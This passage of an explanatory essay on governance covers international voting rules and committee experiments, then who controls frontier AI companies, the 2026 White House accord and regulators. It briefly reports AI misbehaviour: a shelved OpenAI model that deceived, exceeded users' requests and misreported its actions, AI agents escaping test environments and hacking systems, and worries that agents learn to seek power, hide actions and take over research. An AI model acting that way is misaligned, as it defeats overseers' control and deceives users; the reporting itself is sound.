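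Blake and Payton's coding also misses some privileges, because it records the rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body, which nearly always includes every member. In the seabed and atomic energy agencies, the leading states are protected in a smaller council or board. Intelsat could count as having equal or weighted voting, depending on whether the coder looked at its assembly or its board.

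Large technical projects have used both equal and weighted voting. Members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have one vote each, although some observers pushed for weighted votes when it began. At ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have about 9 per cent each, in line with their contributions. But ITER's budget and the choice of its director-general require unanimity, so the European Union's extra votes don't help it with either.

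The founders' political systems made no significant difference to the voting rule in Blake and Payton's data. Democracies did not choose equal votes noticeably more often than dictatorships did.

Many organisations seldom vote. Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all have official voting rules but often decide by consensus instead. Blake and Payton argue that members still know who would win a vote and bargain accordingly. In the IMF, for instance, consensus means that directors with enough votes already agree. Gould (2016) argues that consensus is becoming more common, and that democratic governments like it because it lets them bargain in private. If so, consensus worsens the problem of many hands, because voters at home cannot tell whether their government supported a decision or merely let it pass.

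### How far outside groups get in

Tallberg and colleagues instead measured whether organisations formally let in outsiders such as charities, campaigners and companies. Their sample covers 298 councils, committees and other bodies from 50 organisations between 1950 and 2010. They scored how much outsiders may do and how many kinds of outsider may do it, each from 0 to 4. They then added the two scores and adjusted the total for how permanent the right of access is and how firmly the rules protect it.

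Access grew a lot, especially after 1990. By 2010, 208 of the bodies were at least partly open, and 32 of these offered the strongest kind of access, such as a vote or a right to bring a legal complaint. Another 86, including the IMF's Executive Board, were still completely closed. The average score in 2010 was about 0.8 out of a possible 12.

Outsiders had most access to bodies that monitor whether states keep their promises, and least to bodies that make decisions. Tallberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to what governments need. Campaigners can report abuses that officials would struggle to find, but they are less useful and more of a nuisance when governments are making final compromises. Organisations with more democratic members were more open to outsiders, although democracy had made no difference to their voting rules. Democratic governments seem more willing to let outsiders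 monitor and criticise than to change how much each state's vote counts.

None of this amounts to public control. Company lobbyists count as outsiders, as do human rights groups, and the public elects neither. Formal access also doesn't show whether anyone listens to them.

### Students who set interest rates

Counts can show how common appointed bodies are, but not whether a group decides better than one person. Two teams of economists tested the second question with students who pretended to run a central bank.

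Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan ran an experiment with Princeton students for *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005). The students set the interest rate in a computer model of an economy, alone in some rounds and in groups of five in others. At an unannounced moment, a lasting change in demand pushed inflation and unemployment away from their targets, and random noise made the change hard to spot. Students lost points for missing the targets and for each change to the rate, so reacting to every random fluctuation lowered their scores.

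The groups scored about 3.5 per cent higher than individuals and reacted just as quickly. Groups that had to be unanimous took no longer than groups that decided by majority. Blinder and Morgan got very similar results from a second experiment, in which students had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed.

In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot of the Bank of England ran a similar game with students at the London School of Economics, also in groups of five. Groups again did better than individuals, partly because the other members offset one member's bad play. Lombardelli and her colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to players learning from each other's choices.

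The result on speed seems to contradict Buchanan and Tullock, who expected agreement to become very difficult near unanimity. However, the members of a group shared one score, so nobody could gain by holding out. Blinder and Morgan also measured delay in simulated quarters, meaning how much data a group saw before it acted. A group that argued for half an hour over the same figures would not have counted as slow. This measure makes sense for a central bank that meets every six weeks, but much less for someone who has to respond to a missile warning.

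### Rare choices and rival interests

Groups do better partly because their members make different mistakes. If each of five people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of them will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same briefing and make the same mistakes, the group will be right only 60 per cent of the time. On a misleading problem, where each person has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than any one member.

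Real committees can easily lose this advantage. Attlee left likely objectors out of the group that decided to build Britain's bomb, and governors of the Federal Reserve mostly followed their chair for decades. In a later experiment with Berkeley students, Blinder and Morgan found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. But the student leaders had no power over anyone's career, so the experiment is weak evidence about committees whose members fear their chair.

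The students also played many short rounds and saw their scores, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets that much practice at deciding whether to release a dangerous technology, and some mistakes are permanent. For those decisions, the voting rule may matter more than the number of people. Suppose each of five members has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a project, again independently. Under majority rule, they will approve a dangerous project about 0.9 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, the figure falls to 0.001 per cent, but they will block 41 per cent of safe projects. Which rule is better depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much the safe projects are worth.

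A more fundamental difference is that the students all accepted the same goal and disagreed only about how to reach it, while companies that dispute control of a technology want different things, and each has reasons to hide what it knows. When members disagree about the goal, no score can measure whether the group got it right. The experiments are good evidence for letting a committee handle a technical job with a settled goal, such as estimating the risk of a reactor design. They don't show that a committee should choose the goal, or that rivals would form a committee because it decides well.

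### What a count of disputes would need

The counts begin with institutions, so they can't show whether a contest over control led to any particular form. A better dataset would begin with disputes. To find them, researchers could draw a random sample from a list of technologies compiled for another purpose, such as patent classes or licensing laws, without knowing who ended up in control. They would search for rival claims to each technology, including claims that failed or that nobody outside the industry noticed. Technologies that nobody fought over should stay in the sample for comparison.

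For each dispute, the researchers would record what each party could withhold before the outcome was known, who had the final say on the disputed decision, and who could remove or punish those people. They would check again ten or twenty years later to see whether the arrangement had lasted. One team should code the leverage and another the outcome, to reduce hindsight bias.

A hundred independent disputes would be barely enough for a first count. If committees and coalitions won 60 of them, the usual margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish that result from an even split. But if the settlements came in groups of five that had copied each other, the sample would give only as much information as 20 independent disputes, and the margin would be over 20 points. Researchers would therefore have to trace who copied whom, as Jordana and colleagues tried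 to do for agencies.

A clear difference between contested and uncontested technologies may not be caused by the contest. People fight hardest over technologies that are valuable or dangerous, and governments might put those under a special body anyway. The most useful comparison would be between similar technologies, only some of which became contested, for reasons unrelated to their value or danger, such as a leak or a close election that gave one side an unexpected ally.

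## Who can stop a frontier AI company from within

Outsiders have few ways to quickly stop a company that builds *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so much depends on whether anyone inside the company can. At OpenAI, one of a handful of such companies, the directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023 but failed to keep him out.

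### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By 2023 it had a business worth tens of billions of dollars, but the non-profit's board still controlled that business and had no duty to make money for its investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's staff and investors had no vote on the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back four days after the decision, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

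OpenAI's directors could choose who ran the company, but its employees could make it unable to operate by quitting together. The Manhattan Project's scientists had similar leverage in 1945, though no rival had offered to hire all of them at once. A board won't necessarily lose such a fight. OpenAI's directors gave almost no reasons for firing Sam Altman, even to the staff, and a detailed case might have kept some employees on their side.

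OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm found that the previous directors dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. They had also not held a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

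Trust and safety are hard to separate. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about safety from management, so they can't oversee safety if they think management is misleading them.

### A committee that can halt a release

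In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake. Other shareholders could easily outvote that stake, but the Foundation also has a separate right to appoint and remove every director.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, so OpenAI had to bargain with them. Under its agreement with California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which is a veto in the strict sense. The two attorneys general are the only people with a formal role in this arrangement who hold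 elected office.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal committee assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, normally then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes OpenAI's four-person safety committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter said the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company fixed certain problems. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

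Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as an observer, but the other three members were directors of both. Altman also sat on both boards when the new structure began. To replace the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves. In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum were largely the same people. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Other companies may adopt something similar, since September's White House accord calls for board committees.

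### Why Paul Christiano joined

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people intend), joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He also attends the company's board meetings, without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable.

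He worries most that AI could fully take over AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and he thinks this acceleration could lead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Companies also train their AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

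Christiano joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it acts well. He adds that joining neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

The acceleration he fears would happen inside the company, among models that no customer has used, but the committee's clearest power is over releases. Its authority over safety procedures might also cover internal research, but a company could follow excellent release rules while its unreleased models did the most dangerous work.

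### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its own actions.

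The reasons for stopping the release are fairly clear, but neither Ray nor Kanchwala says who decided. Management may have acted on its own, the committee may have ordered the stop, or managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object.

OpenAI's earlier decisions that summer make the first explanation plausible:

- In August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming Astra model. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
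- It had paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August.
- OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use.

OpenAI took all these steps in the company's name. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was also fairly cheap, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers would not have liked a model that misled them about its work, so the decision that was safer was partly also the more profitable one.

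The committee may still have mattered. Managers who know it can block a release have a reason to withdraw a weak model first, much as members of Intelsat had little reason to force a vote they would lose. The committee's power would be much clearer if it had stopped a release that Altman had approved, but as far as outsiders know, it never has.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

OpenAI's committee is part of the Foundation's board. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, instead put an outside trust above its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the legal status of a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public interest but leaves them directly accountable only to shareholders. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

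When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its board had seven seats. The trust elects and removes four directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a jointly owned company that holds a single special share. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

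Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Suppliers could have some leverage through contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing, though Zinner notes that the existence of these contracts does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

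The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the planned special share as a way to protect the founders from outside shareholders. It was the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the special share. If they can't reach a majority, the special share's votes follow those of the ordinary shares. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. But if one left, the other six could split three to three, and the ordinary shareholders would then decide.

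### The seventh seat

Four seats out of seven would give the trust a majority, but the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of the four, a "designated" seat, and let employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee.

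Suppose three directors vote with the trust, three vote with the founders, and the designated director votes alone. A decision needs four votes, so any two of these three blocs can win together. Each bloc therefore has a Banzhaf index of one third, and the designated director has as much formal power as either group of three. Real directors owe legal duties to the company and need not vote with whoever elected them, but the example shows why a rule about a single seat matters.

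A vacancy can matter just as much. One of the trust's four seats was empty in October. loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under the charter in force before the company went public, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He was one of the three directors the trust had not elected, so if those three had disagreed with the three it had elected, he would have decided the matter.

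OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its employees some formal power through a class of shares with voting rights on limited matters only. It is hard to guess which side they would take in a dispute, since they may care about both the company's mission and the value of their shares.

### What the trust could do about a dangerous model

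*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would have to win a board vote before the launch. Even then, the board might not make the decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to Anthropic's board on releases.

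Accounts differ on whether the trust has a veto over anything else. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, mentions a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from just before the prospectus, says the trust can block major decisions under undisclosed terms. Advance notice alone would let the trustees object before the board acts, but not block the decision.

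The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. In late October there were four: Neil Shah, who leads a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, who once chaired the Federal Open Market Committee. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four made their name in AI safety, and they might be much better at detecting deception by a chief executive than by a model.

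### How the rules can change

The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so no single election could replace most of it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust until then.

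Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. The charter in force before the flotation required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that a supermajority of shareholders, a fixed proportion well above half, could amend the trust itself, and Anthropic confirmed that this would not need the trustees' consent. The trust agreement, which presumably contains the details, was not public in October.

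The size of that supermajority matters a great deal, as does whether the founders' special share counts towards it. If the special share counts and the threshold is 75 per cent, the founders would need 24.9 of the other 49.9 percentage points, or about half the votes of ordinary shareholders. At 85 per cent, they would need about 70 per cent of those votes. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would make either threshold somewhat easier to reach.

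### Companies whose founders have the votes

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no known equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind still belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a post but not on the release of a model. In February 2026, Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which he controls.

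In frontier AI companies whose founders have nearly sole authority, safety staff can only advise, and management can change the written policies. These companies are evidence against the expectation that committees and coalitions end up in control. Alphabet is a partial exception, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin need each other's votes.

### The five questions

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's co-founders |
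|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Nobody, since the founders are the original members |
| How much do their votes count? | Equally, as far as is known | Equally when they choose trustees | A majority of founders directs 50.1% of the general vote |
| What can they veto? | The release of a model | No release, as far as is known | Almost anything that needs a general shareholder vote |
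| What must they disclose? | Little, since its proceedings are confidential | Little, since no rule requires it to file public reports | The company's public filings describe their voting power |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation's board | The other trustees, by not renewing a term; shareholders may be able to change the trust itself | Nobody, while at least three remain |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a particular model, but most of its first members also helped to run the company. Anthropic's trustees are less involved in the business and can change who governs it, but they would struggle to stop a release at short notice. Users have no vote in either company, and the votes of people who buy Anthropic's shares almost never matter.

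### What the documents leave out

Someone who had read all of OpenAI's governing documents on 16 November 2023 would have expected the board to win a dispute with Altman, because the documents gave the directors the power to dismiss him. They could not show how many employees were prepared to leave with him. Similarly, a prospectus can show that Anthropic's trust elects four directors, but not whether those directors would delay a profitable model or whether a trustee's private warning has already changed management's plans.

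Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee in 2025. He told O'Brien that its commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody knew which yet. A year later it is still hard to tell which, although the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the kind of decision the committee exists to make.

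Some secrecy is reasonable, because minutes about a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. But the Federal Open Market Committee, whose discussions can move markets, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. OpenAI's committee could at least publish annual counts of the releases it reviewed, the releases it delayed, and its disagreements with the chief executive. These counts would not reveal anything dangerous, and they would help outsiders tell whether the committee never needs its veto or is unwilling to use it.

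## Settlements between AI companies and governments in 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, six American companies signed an agreement at the White House that leaves decisions about releasing models to the companies. During the year, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission and several state legislatures used or gained power over the companies that build frontier AI. The companies also proposed limits and a regulator of their own.

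### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

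Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
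3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The text says laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates none.

The scheme depends heavily on the board's committee. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three layers independently misses one serious fault in five. Only 8 faults in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the committee fails to act on a quarter of the faults it hears about, 256 in 1,000 would go uncorrected, and hiring more auditors would hardly change that. At Meta and xAI, the committee's members would owe their seats to a founder who controls the votes.

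The accord has no legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also defended it by saying it was very hard for anyone to get into such complex models, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

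When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which may have the most applicable powers. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when a firm broke its own privacy policy. A signatory that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a similar case, though this would be an indirect way to enforce a safety promise.

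The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared it to a constitution and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start", as did Zuckerberg, who had opposed a stronger scheme that summer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

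The accord's terms are weak because they could be no stricter than Trump and two chief executives would accept. Trump opposed new legislation, and the two executives, whose signatures the accord needed, had argued against new rules. The accord also does little to solve the commitment problem, because a company that broke its word would lose some goodwill but no money or votes.

### A regulator without a government

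*Self-regulation* means that an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with or without the backing of a public authority. No public authority backs the accord, but for part of the summer the US government seemed ready to do so.

In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). Each published a plan in July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. That month the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations)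 suggested that the companies and the government might soon agree on a regulator.

White House officials drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had both publicly opposed new regulation, and *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

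Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. 李 adds that it would specify how the companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already tests some of them.

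The model for this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. More of its governors must come from outside the industry than from inside.

FINRA regulates its industry under close supervision from a public body, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

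The planned Standards Authority would do a job like FINRA's, but without a supervisor. The companies have not explained how it would enforce its rulings, and as far as is known, membership would be voluntary. A member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA would lose most of its business.

### Who gains from a private standard

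Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has a business interest in this, but he has a point. If a round of required tests cost $20 million, it would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million, so the larger company might well support the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

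The Standards Authority's initial scope makes the charge harder to judge. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably not face evaluation at first, though they might later if their models became capable enough. That would spare small firms the cost of evaluation for a while. But the Authority would also decide which models are capable enough, so its founders could help decide when their competitors come under the rules.

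Supporters have practical arguments for a private body. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and first proposed this one, thinks that large-scale testing needs expensive computers and world-class staff, and that most of the money would have to come from the industry. Some members of the working group also doubt that the Commerce Department's centre has the resources for the job. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control.

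*Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened Gadinis's argument. Congress could create an AI commission, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A private board would be safer from the president, but voters would have even less influence over it. Much would then depend on who appoints the board and whether its members need the companies' money. The reported candidates for its top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

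In early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the Standards Authority had opened or chosen a chief executive. In the meantime, the three companies could not easily stop each other from withdrawing.

### What the administration did by itself

While the White House was praising self-policing, other parts of the executive branch were fighting Anthropic, one of the signatories. The company had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

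In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

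This is a dispute about control because the maker and the buyer both claim the right to decide what a model may be used for. The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every company that can update a model after selling it has some ability to influence it, so the government could make the same argument about any of them.

In mid-2026 the administration also used export controls to get Anthropic models suspended. These controls let the government bar a company from supplying goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and judicial review, so a company has few quick ways to contest one. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that the White House, despite its commitment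 to deregulation, had not hesitated to regulate a company that refused to remove protections from its technology. Anthropic released new models that autumn.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun in the summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

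The Federal Trade Commission is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can demand answers and seek penalties. But the President can now dismiss its members at will, so he could probably end the investigation or direct it at a company he dislikes. The same is true of the officials who run export controls. These powers can affect a company within days, which no board committee or planned standards body has yet managed to do. They may be used to protect public safety or to pursue a private quarrel. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation matter partly because a judge can ask the government which of these purposes the designation served.

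### What legislatures have settled

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, although polls suggest that most Americans want more rules. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks technical progress has made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. The existing laws come from three states and the European Union.

| Law | In force | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
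| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large developers must have independent audits every year from 2028 |
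| The EU's AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers |

The three state laws mostly govern what companies must document and whom they must tell. None requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's elected attorney general can sue those that don't. Its law therefore makes enforceable the kind of promise that the White House accord leaves companies to keep voluntarily, though companies still write the promises themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

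The European Union can impose much larger fines than New York. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company could treat that as a minor expense. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

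The European Commission is the only body in the table that can keep a model off a large market. National governments nominate its 27 members, one from each country, and the directly elected European Parliament must approve them as a group. Parliament can also dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. It has never done so, but in 1999 an entire Commission resigned when Parliament seemed about to. The Commission is therefore a committee that elected politicians can punish, though voters who disliked its decisions on AI could respond only slowly.

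The Commission may soon use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could not regulate this sort of testing. Its authority would begin only when a model reaches customers, and some of the worst accidents could happen before that.

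Britain has chosen a softer approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its AI Security Institute promises to help companies develop good practice and says it does not seek to mandate anything.

The American laws may not be secure either. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and some members have already tried.

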